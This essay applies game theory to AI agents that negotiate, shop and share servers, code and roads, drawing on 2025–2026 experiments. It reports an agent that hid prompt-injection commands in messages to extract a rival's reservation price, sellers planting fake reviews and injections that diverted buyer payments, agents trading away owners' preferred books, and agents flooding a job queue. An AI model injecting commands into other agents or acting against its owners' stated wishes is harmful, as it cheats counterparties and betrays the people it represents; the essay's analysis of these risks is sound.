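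When the number of messages is limited, whoever makes the last offer can demand nearly everything. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested language models under such limits. When two copies of GPT-5.1 had full information, 17 of 30 negotiations included a final offer, and in 13 of those the demand had gone up. With only coarse information, there were 5 final offers, and the demand had gone up in 2. Knowing more about the other side seems to have made the agents more willing to try an ultimatum.

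### Why worthwhile deals fail

In Rubinstein's game, the two sides know each other's limits and patience, so the first offer is always acceptable and no deal is lost. Real bargainers keep their limits private. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side knows only its own limit, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile at all, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. A side that admits how much it would gain gets a worse price, so both sides understate their gain, and some worthwhile deals fall through.

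A procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in the same year illustrates the size of the loss. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) adapts it to test language models over several rounds. In the original, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers two-thirds of its limit plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two-thirds of its limit plus $25. A buyer with a limit of $80 then offers about $62 and a seller with a limit of $60 asks for $65, so they miss a deal worth $20.

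The buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's, so 44% of worthwhile deals fail. The failed deals are the least valuable ones and account for about 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do better on average in this case. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* argues that impossibility results like this one have held through every change in trading technology, and that only their cost has changed.

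Language models also miss deals that would benefit both sides. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?*, a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had reached a final price of 26, which would have earned the seller 3.6 (86% of the surplus) and the buyer 0.6. The seller rejected it, and both got nothing. The paper presents this as an example of a false claim about costs.

### Two agents that both want a fair price

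Owners' instructions to be fair may not prevent such failures, because each agent knows only its own limit. Suppose both bicycle agents try to split the surplus equally. The fair price is $55, halfway between the two limits, but each agent has to estimate the other's limit to find it.

- The buyer's agent guesses that the seller would take $30, so it considers (70 + 30)/2 = $50 fair.
- The seller's agent guesses that the buyer would pay $80, so it considers (80 + 40)/2 = $60 fair.

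If each agent refuses any price worse than its own fair price, they don't trade, even though neither has lied or asked for more than half. The gap between the two fair prices is half the sum of the two errors, here (10 + 10)/2, or $10. When errors are equally likely in both directions, half of the deals fail, however small the errors are. Some flexibility prevents most of these failures. Here, if each agent accepts a price $5 worse than its fair price, they can trade at $55.

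The agents may also disagree about which rule should divide the gains. Suppose they are splitting a pie, and one of them values its share at the square root of its size, so each extra slice is worth less to it than the last. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains, gives the other agent 67% of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both agents the same fraction of the most they could each get, gives the other agent 62%. If each agent insists on the rule that favours it, their claims add up to 105% of the pie.

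In *Sharing the Road* (2026), simulated agents for automated and human-driven vehicles bargained over road space. In one deadlock, the first agent lowered its claim from 85% to 65% over five rounds while the second raised its claim from 30% to 50%, so the claims added up to 115% at both the start and the end. In another negotiation, the agent for human drivers argued from safety and fairness, while the agent for automated vehicles argued that its vehicles could drive closer together. Both still kept lowering their claims and moved towards a possible division. The agents gave different justifications in both negotiations, so the difference was that only one agent lowered its claim in the deadlock.

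### Agreements that waste value

Agents can reach a deal that isn't a good one. Most contracts cover more than a price, and both sides can gain by conceding whatever matters less to them. For example, a landlord might accept a lower rent from a tenant who signs for two years.

*Mind or Message?* (2026) found that language models are good at reaching agreement but poor at finding deals that maximize the two sides' joint value. Its 160 pairs of agents agreed 96.2% of the time, after about six turns, but the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome, yet 76.6% of the deals failed to include it. Choosing at random among the packages acceptable to both sides would have lost only 3.7 percentage points more value and done about as well on the shared issue.

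Agents sometimes reach worse deals than they could, partly because they split a resource equally instead of asking what the other side needs. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents with different projects to complete asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended with a worse result than the agents could have reached.

### Project Deal

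The experimenters chose the payoffs in all of those tests, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) the agents bargained over things people owned. In December 2025, 69 of the company's staff in San Francisco each spent less than ten minutes telling the Claude model what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how to negotiate. Each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging service without consulting the staff they represented.

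Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and revealed only afterwards which one was real. Every agent in the real market and one other ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the people they represented then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

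The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. For scale, the median price across the four markets was $12.

| | Effect of having Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | About 2 more per person |
| Price when selling an item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying an item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |

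In the clearest example, a broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same owner and buyer. In a market where Opus represented both sides, the seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they split the difference. The buyer's agent had already said it could spend up to $100, which a careful negotiator would not have revealed. If the limits in these conversations were genuine, both prices were acceptable to both sides, and using the better model only moved $27 from one colleague to the other.

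No goods changed hands in the two mixed markets, so the comparison between models is a simulation based on real people's wishes. Anthropic also warns that the price effects may be overstated if Opus was better at picking which deals to pursue. But models were assigned at random, so the results can't be explained by who chose which model.

Instructions to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but this was mostly because they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews.

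People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus were rated 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. This is not surprising, because owners see the price their agent got but not the price a better agent would have got. Owners of weak agents therefore have little reason to replace them, so the disadvantage could last.

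In September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* described a more controlled sequel in which staff at six offices traded books. The researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model mattered more than the instructions. The agents' main problem was that they knew too little about their owners, so an agent could bargain well and still get the wrong book. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

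### Negotiation competitions

Instructions made more difference in a competition that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues organised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now very old. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations.

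The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, which earned them more overall in the lease and job negotiations, but they got less from each deal than other agents did. Dominant agents got more from each deal, but the two sides together gained less. This fits Chicken fairly well, since insisting helps only if the other side yields.

Toughness helped here but not in Project Deal, possibly because entrants in the competition had days to test and rewrite their instructions, whereas Anthropic's staff just mentioned a preference in an interview. Another possible reason is that the competition produced about 150 times as many negotiations as there were deals in all four of Anthropic's markets, which made much smaller effects detectable.

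The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, a tactic that would not work on a person. It hid commands in its messages that made the other side's model reveal what it was prepared to offer. Whenever the other agent then proposed anything worse, the first agent asked how it was supposed to do that. An agent that knows the other side's reservation price can offer barely more than that and keep almost the whole surplus.

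Other agents rated this one among the worst 4% to deal with, so it did not win the overall prize. The best all-round agent instead planned at length before each negotiation and had safeguards against revealing its plans. It ranked above 93% of agents for value claimed and 99% for value created. It failed to reach a deal in nearly one in five negotiations, which was still one of the lowest failure rates in the competition.

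Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, has run more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over job and lease contracts, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report. Prompt injection appeared in these negotiations too, in an attempt to extract private information. Vaccaro said capable agents could help people who cannot afford a professional negotiator, but could also strengthen those with the most resources if they get the best agents.

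### Negotiating software in use

Companies already use such software, but mostly to bargain with people. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using a platform from the firm Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not handle one by one. The supplier's side is a person answering a chatbot, so the deployed agent is not yet bargaining with another agent. In Rubinstein's terms, the software is very patient, because Walmart loses almost nothing by going another round, while a small supplier waiting for a contract may be in a hurry.

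As an example of agents on both sides of a negotiation, Vaccaro and colleagues cite a November 2023 CNBC report about a legal contract that AI negotiated without human involvement. A single contract cannot show how often such agents fail to agree or how they divide the gains. Project Deal is better evidence, though its traders were colleagues with $100 of the company's money.

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) cites an October 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers negotiate, to understand how they press a client's case while still respecting the other side. A person familiar with the work said Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, 凤凰网 reports. Open questions included how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. Anthropic had also explored having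 users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. The company declined to comment, and none of this is announced policy.

A signed document could affect the price as well as the agent's conduct. If a buyer's document forbids paying more than $50 for the bicycle, and the seller's agent can read it, the seller does best by accepting $50. The buyer has committed to insisting on that limit, and in Chicken the side that commits first wins. But if the seller's document forbids accepting less than $60, the two agents cannot trade until an owner changes the terms. Frequent checks with the user would help in that case, but would cause some delay.

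### Why collusion is less likely here

When two shops keep their prices high, the loss falls on buyers, who have no part in the arrangement. In a sale between one buyer and one seller, both sides are represented, and a better price for one is a worse price for the other. Unequal splits and missed deals are therefore much more likely than collusion, and the experiments have found many cases of both. A buyer that can turn to other sellers will also accept a narrower range of prices, because its alternative is better than no deal.

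Agents could still cooperate at their owners' expense. In Anthropic's book market, agents with tough instructions did slightly better, according to 凤凰网, while some of the more cooperative ones deliberately accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. Colleagues sharing free books may be happy with that, but someone paying an agent to negotiate a salary probably wouldn't be.

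## Marketplaces with many buying and selling agents

In the bicycle negotiation, each agent could only reach a deal with the other or go without one. A buyer's agent that can message hundreds of sellers' agents has to decide when to stop looking. The sellers' agents compete to be chosen, and what helps them win depends on how the buyer's agent decides.

### When to stop looking

Suppose sellers' prices for a pair of headphones are spread evenly between $40 and $60, and the buyer's agent learns one price at a time. If the best price so far is r, one more quote is lower with probability (r − 40)/20 and then saves (r − 40)/2 on average. The expected saving is therefore

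(r − 40)² / 40.

The agent should stop once the expected saving from another quote is no more than the cost of getting it. If a person's time makes each quote cost $2.50, the person should accept the first price of $50 or less, which takes two quotes on average. An agent whose quotes cost 10 cents each should wait for a price of $42 or less, which takes ten quotes on average. The person pays $45 on average and the agent pays $41.

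Cheap search does not guarantee low prices, however, because sellers also choose what to charge. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that prices can still rise to what a monopolist would charge. If every seller charges $42 and another quote costs 10 cents, one seller can charge $42.09, because a buyer who has reached it would have to spend 10 cents to save 9. Every other seller can do the same, so the price keeps rising. This result depends on buyers getting quotes one by one, so a buyer's agent can avoid it by asking several sellers at once and comparing their prices.

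### How the buyer's rule sets the sellers' game

Say that two sellers each pay $40 for the headphones, and the buyer's agent will accept any price up to $50.

| Rule of the buyer's agent | What wins the sale | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first acceptable offer | Speed | $50 |
| Wait for both offers and take the cheaper | Price | Close to $40 |

Under the first-offer rule, a seller gains by answering first, but not by charging less than $50 or offering better headphones than the agent requires. If the sellers are equally fast, each earns $5 per order on average, while a faster one would earn the full $10. If a faster system costs $3 per order, the sellers face the same payoffs as the trading firms that race for faster links. Both buy the system, and each ends up with $2 per order.

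The programmer of the buyer's agent sets its rule for choosing before sellers make their offers, so this is a leader-follower game with the programmer as leader. If sellers knew that the agent would wait a minute before choosing, they would compete on price, and the wait would barely inconvenience the agent's owner.

### Magentic Marketplace

For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to see how language models handle this. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses. The customers want either a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and each asks for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase takes four steps.

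1. The customer's agent searches for businesses.
2. It messages some of them to ask about prices and extras.
3. The businesses' agents reply and send priced proposals.
4. The customer's agent pays for one.

A customer whose items cost $11 on average values a complete order at $22 and an incomplete one at zero. A customer who pays $10 therefore gains $12 if the order is complete and loses $10 if it isn't. Consumer welfare in the study is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers.

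When each agent received the three best matches from a perfect search, GPT-4.1 came very close to the highest possible total welfare. Welfare was lower in the more realistic version, where agents wrote their own queries and paged through lists of ten businesses. Even there, the leading companies' models did better than buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, so the agents learned useful information about extras from their conversations.

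Longer lists of search results made the outcome worse. The table gives approximate welfare in dollars, out of a possible 2,200 or so, from Microsoft's summary, *Magentic Marketplace*. The lower figure for GPT-5 comes from the summary's chart, which matches the 44% fall in the paper.

| Model | 3 search results | 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
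| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

Extra options can't hurt a buyer that searches well, since it can ignore them. Most of these models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted ones that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged every business and still did worse. The agents tended to accept early proposals, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that messaging more unsuitable businesses makes a poor proposal more likely to arrive early.

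### The advantage of answering first

To measure that tendency, the researchers recorded which of three proposals each agent accepted. These are the shares reported by Microsoft.

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13% | 7% |

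Bansal and colleagues estimate that businesses that answer first have a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the smallest they found was 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 choosing among contractors. They warn that businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving their products.

The shares are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 purchases. In a companion test of whether the order of search results mattered, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first proposal, and the test shows only that the agents don't wait, not how much better a later offer would have to be for them to choose it. The losses with longer search lists are better evidence that taking the first proposal harms customers, though those losses have other causes too.

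A marketplace could also remove the race itself by holding all proposals for a moment and delivering them together, as a batch auction would with orders on a stock exchange.

### Sellers that make things up

A seller can also try to win by deceiving the buyer's agent. In some of Bansal and colleagues' tests, businesses' descriptions included fake awards, fake reviews or warnings of food poisoning at competitors. In other tests, the descriptions contained prompt injections. The strong version included a claim of an emergency and an instruction not to contact the competitors.

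| Model | Fake awards and reviews | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Clear effect | Often diverted all payments |

These models are all old now, and the stronger ones already resisted most of the tricks. Where agents can be fooled, the sellers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A fake award costs nothing and wins sales from honest rivals, so every seller posts one. No seller then gains an advantage, and buyers can no longer learn anything from real awards.

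### Why double auctions work for people

Only the businesses named prices in Magentic Marketplace, but in a double auction, which most stock exchanges use, buyers name them too. The market displays the highest bid from any buyer and the lowest ask from any seller. A new offer has to improve on one of these, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask.

The economist Vernon Smith tested this market on people in 1962. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026). They used 11 buyers, with limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers with the same range of limits. Each agent knows only its own limit and can trade one unit per round.

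At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so this is the competitive price. At $2.50, eight sellers would want to trade but only four buyers would, so the leftover sellers would lower their prices. At $1.50, the leftover buyers would bid more. Traders don't need to know each other's limits for this to work. They also have less reason to hold out for a better price, the behavior that ruins two-party haggling, because the other side can trade with a rival.

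People find the competitive price quickly. In 1993, Gode and Sunder showed that even programs that made random offers, and whose only restriction was never to trade at a loss, captured nearly all the possible gains.

### Language models in a double auction

Struski and colleagues ran five rounds with each model and repeated the whole experiment ten times. Each round had 300 turns, and in each turn a randomly chosen trader could make an offer. The price spread in the table is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

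| Traders | Spread, round 1 | Spread, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Gains captured, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | $2.03 | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | $2.13 | 6.2 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | $2.24 | 4.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | $1.82 | 3.5 | 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as people do. The larger models still missed about 30% of the gains in the last round, mainly because they failed to complete trades. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent, and at that pace it takes 150 such offers to close a $1.50 gap. GPT-5.4 almost never accepted the other side's price until the gap was nearly zero, and rounds often ended before that happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted when the gap was about 50 cents.

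Once a bid and an ask are close, each side wants the other to accept, so the game resembles Chicken. A trader who waits risks ending up with no deal, either because neither side accepts or because a rival takes the trade. The models seem to have underestimated both risks. Struski and colleagues concede that more turns might have produced more trades, but they argue that a slow market is a worse market. They also caution against concluding that smaller models trade better, since they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

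Their result may weaken some of the evidence that language models collude. Other researchers have treated high prices and repeated one-cent cuts as signs of collusion, but models that miss the competitive price without colluding could produce the same patterns.

### When everyone knows everyone's limits

*Who Should Know What?* tested whether traders do better when they know one another's limits. It used a simpler double auction, in which three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The researchers told the agents either the ranking of the traders' limits or the exact limits, and ran 30 markets for each of ten models. The table shows the share of possible gains that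 five of the models captured.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Exact limits lowered the gains for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auction still matched the right buyers and sellers, but the buyers' bids no longer reached the sellers' asking prices.

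If a buyer with a limit of $80 and a seller with a limit of $40 know little about each other, they might bid $70 and ask $50, and trade at $60. If they know each other's limits, the buyer may bid only $50 and the seller may ask $70, and then they don't trade. Any price from $40 to $80 is an equilibrium if both name it, but the buyer prefers a lower price and the seller a higher one, so full information leaves them with a coordination problem. As this example suggests, the losses were concentrated in markets where the buyer's and seller's limits were far apart even in the least valuable worthwhile trade.

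When the researchers gave exact limits only to buyers, the sellers' share of the gains fell, and the buyers' share fell when only sellers had them. Each side therefore has a reason to seek this information, even though the market does worse when both sides have it.

These agents had only one attempt, so an auction with repeated offers might have recovered some of the lost trades. But with rankings only, all five models in the table captured over 90% of the gains in one attempt, more than GPT-5.4 did with hundreds of turns. The models and markets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that letting agents keep improving an offer by a cent may do more harm than good.

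### What is deployed at the end of 2026

Shopping agents are now widely used, though not mainly for buying. Meta's Muse, launched in September, passed ten million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks, and about a quarter of them have shopped with it, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026). *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a competitor called dots, also in September. OpenAI and Google have each published a protocol that lets a shop hand its checkout to an agent. Some retailers also have their own agents, such as Amazon's Rufus, which answers shoppers' questions.

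The announcements make the sales sound larger than they are. Shopify said that agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday, but *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that nobody has put a dollar figure on those sales. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) cites Adobe's figure of a rise of more than 150%, but that is a rise in visits that AI services sent to shops, not in purchases by agents.

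Agents place few actual orders. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the agents' share at one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. 凤凰网 gives 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. These figures must measure different things, but all are below 0.5%.

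Orders placed by agents have grown quickly from almost none. On the network of the fraud-prevention company Forter, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). In the week of Black Friday, 80% of agents' orders went through shops' ordinary web pages and 20% through a protocol.

These counts don't show how many purchases had language-model agents on both sides, as the 186 deals in Anthropic's Project Deal experiment did. Even an order through a protocol needs only a checkout on the seller's side, so such purchases are probably a small part of an already tiny share. However, many of the shops that Muse visits may use simpler agents, such as repricing software. In that case, the seller's program posts a price for everyone, and the buyer's agent accepts it or looks elsewhere. This is a leader-follower game with no haggling, and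 it is much closer to ordinary online shopping than to Magentic Marketplace.

### Whether shops must let agents in

An agent can search only the shops that allow it to. According to 凤凰网, the company Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let AI assistants complete a purchase. Amazon has blocked Muse and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent, Comet. eBay, United Airlines and the department store Kohl's also restrict agents.

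Two similar shops deciding whether to admit agents might face payoffs like these.

| | Rival blocks agents | Rival admits agents |
|---|---|---|
| Block agents | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| Admit agents | 12, 7 | 8, 8 |

If only one of two competing shops admits AI agents, it wins orders from the other, but if both admit them, the agents compare the shops' prices. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which shoppers benefit if both shops "defect" by admitting agents. A retailer as large as Amazon may be playing a different game. If few shoppers would leave because it blocks their agents, blocking is its best choice whatever other shops do. Amazon also sells advertising, and Marketplace notes that agents are less susceptible than people to online ads.

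Another reason for shops to be cautious is that agents still make mistakes. Visa gave 22 models 15 shopping tasks, without real payments, and 42.8% of the runs failed. In 54% of the failed runs, the model decided to buy something anyway. There is no settled rule on who pays for such errors. The electronics retailer Best Buy disclaims responsibility for them in its terms, while American Express plans to protect customers from wrong charges by registered agents. Only 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026).

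## Agents that share servers, code and roads

In the headphones example, a buyer's agent kept asking for quotes until another one wasn't worth the 10 cents it would cost the agent, and it ignored what each quote cost the shop. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, has described an agent that reads 1,000 restaurants' websites to plan one dinner, where a person would look at two or three. SecurityLab's *Вместо посетителей — счёт за серверы* (2026) explains that the other 999 restaurants pay to serve their pages and get no customer.

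Agents that share servers, code and roads play a congestion game, in which a resource gets worse for each user as more players choose it. The usual example is drivers choosing between roads, and *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) treats routing games and congestion games as practically the same thing.

### One request too many

Suppose ten agents share a server. An answer from an idle server is worth 110 cents, but every request slows the server and lowers the value of every answer by 1 cent. If each agent sends six requests, each answer is worth 50 cents and each agent earns $3.00.

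If one agent now sends a seventh request, the value of every answer falls by a cent, to 49 cents. That agent earns $3.43, which is 43 cents more than before, while the other nine lose a total of 54 cents on their 54 answers.

| Requests per agent | Each agent earns | One agent's gain from one more request | Loss to the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $3.00 | 43 cents | 54 cents |
| 8 | $2.40 | 21 cents | 72 cents |
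| 10 | $1.00 | −1 cent | 90 cents |

The agents stop adding requests only when each sends ten, which is the Nash equilibrium.

This resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, except that each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other nine agents send nothing, the tenth should send 55 requests, and if they send 110 it should send none. An agent that floods the server first can therefore make the others hold back, as in Chicken. Losses also grow with the number of agents. Two agents on this server would lose about 11% of the best possible total, while ten lose 67%, because each bears a smaller part of the delay it causes. Retaliation is also harder in a larger group, because an agent can punish an overuser only by sending more requests itself, which also hurts the agents that kept to the limit.

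Unlike sellers who keep prices high, agents that agree to hold back here don't harm anybody outside the game.

### Agents that all make the same choice

Sometimes the servers can handle the total load, and the agents only need to spread out. Suppose 100 agents choose between two identical servers, and each agent waits one second for every agent on its server. If they split evenly, everyone waits 50 seconds. But if they all see that the first server was less busy a moment ago and choose it, everyone waits 100 seconds. Next time, they may all switch to the second.

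If each agent tossed a coin instead, the average wait would be 50.5 seconds, almost as good as a perfect split. Coin tosses work less well in small groups. Two agents would wait 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 1 second if they split perfectly.

Agents that run on the same model can collide even without a shared signal. The 30 agents in Anthropic's software project all started at the same moment with the task of building a game, and 18 of them picked the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a separate line of work on the code, so each agent needed its own, but the choice of name hardly mattered. Even if all 30 had chosen the same words, adding a random four-digit number would have left only a 4% chance of any two names matching.

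When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either ray tracers, which draw images by following rays of light, or compilers that can compile themselves. Agents working on similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could communicate.

### The job queue and the early internet

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The agents wasted nearly all of those requests, but we can't tell how many jobs they lost because Anthropic doesn't report how many the system could have handled.

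If a free place goes to whichever agent asks next, asking twice as often gives an agent nearly twice the chance of getting it. Once every agent does this, their chances are back where they began and the system has to refuse more requests. A queue that served agents in the order they first asked would remove the reason to ask again.

Computers on the early internet had a similar problem. In October 1986, the speed of a connection between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Two years later, the engineer Van Jacobson explained that when the network was too busy to deliver data, computers sent the data again, which made the network busier.

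Jacobson solved this by having each computer speed up gradually while its data gets through and halve its speed when some is lost. Suppose two computers sharing a link with a capacity of 100 units are sending 80 and 20 when it overflows. They drop to 40 and 10, then speed up by equal steps until they reach 65 and 35, and the link overflows again. The gap has halved from 60 to 30, and the next time it will be 15. The computers approach equal shares without exchanging messages or knowing how many others use the link.

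Later versions use different formulas, but the principle still limits congestion. A computer that refused to slow down would take most of the link, so following the rule is not an equilibrium. The rule survives largely because operating systems include it and few people have a reason to replace it. AI agents may be less likely to follow such a rule, since those in the job-queue experiment wrote their own polling programs as soon as the system was busy. A server shared by such agents should probably enforce its limits instead of trusting them to slow down.

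### Building software together

Anthropic also had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. All the games were bad after 12 hours, and giving some swarms fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference.

Agents proposed changes to the shared code in pull requests, which the swarm could merge. The share of pull requests they merged fell as swarms grew, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

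The researchers also measured how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work only because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its files itself. Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, was the only one that worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes, though its level of sharing was high only compared with the other models.

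The agents in a swarm have little conflict of interest because they are all trying to finish the same game. Suppose two of them can each write either the combat system or the map, and duplicate work is worthless.

| | Other writes combat | Other writes map |
|---|---|---|
| Write combat | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Write map | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a pure coordination game with the labels switched. Any rule that gives them different tasks solves it, and neither has a reason to break the rule. (Agents with orders to undo each other's work are in a different game, which the next section covers.)

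One such rule is to claim a task before starting it. When Anthropic's agents built a compiler, each wrote its name in a file for its task and uploaded the file to the shared repository, according to course slides from UT Austin. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes a version in which agents take tasks from a shared queue. This works only if two agents can't claim the same task at once.

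Dividing the tasks doesn't prevent every clash. In an example from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), one agent renames a function while another writes new code that still uses the old name. Each agent's code works on its own, but the combined program fails. This can happen even when agents keep to their own files, so they also need to tell each other when they change code that others depend on, and to test the combined program.

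When tasks hardly depend on each other, coordination is easier but may also matter less. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter as much text. But roughly half of the group's finds were outside the core code that the researchers had assigned to the separate agents. Within the core code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search elsewhere.

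### Navigation apps and the Braess paradox

A navigation app picks the fastest route for each driver, but the drivers it advises slow one another down. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a town each morning by two routes. Each route has a bridge, which takes one minute for every 50 cars that use it, and a ring road, which always takes 25 minutes. The bridge comes first on one route and last on the other. With 500 cars on each route, every trip takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes.

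An app then finds a two-minute side street from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second. The first driver to use it crosses both bridges, skips both ring roads and arrives in 10 + 2 + 10 = 22 minutes. When all 1,000 drivers do the same, the trip takes 20 + 2 + 20 = 42 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because a trip that uses a ring road would now take 45 minutes. This is the Braess paradox, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that an extra road can make everybody's trip longer.

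If only drivers with the app know about the side street, and the rest divide evenly between the old routes, the average travel time depends on how many drivers have the app.

| Drivers with the app | Their trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 35 | 35 |
| 15% | 25 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| 30% | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| 60% | 34 | 41 | 36.8 |
| 100% | 42 | – | 42 |

A driver is always better off with the app, but once more than 30% of drivers have it, the average trip is longer than if nobody had it.

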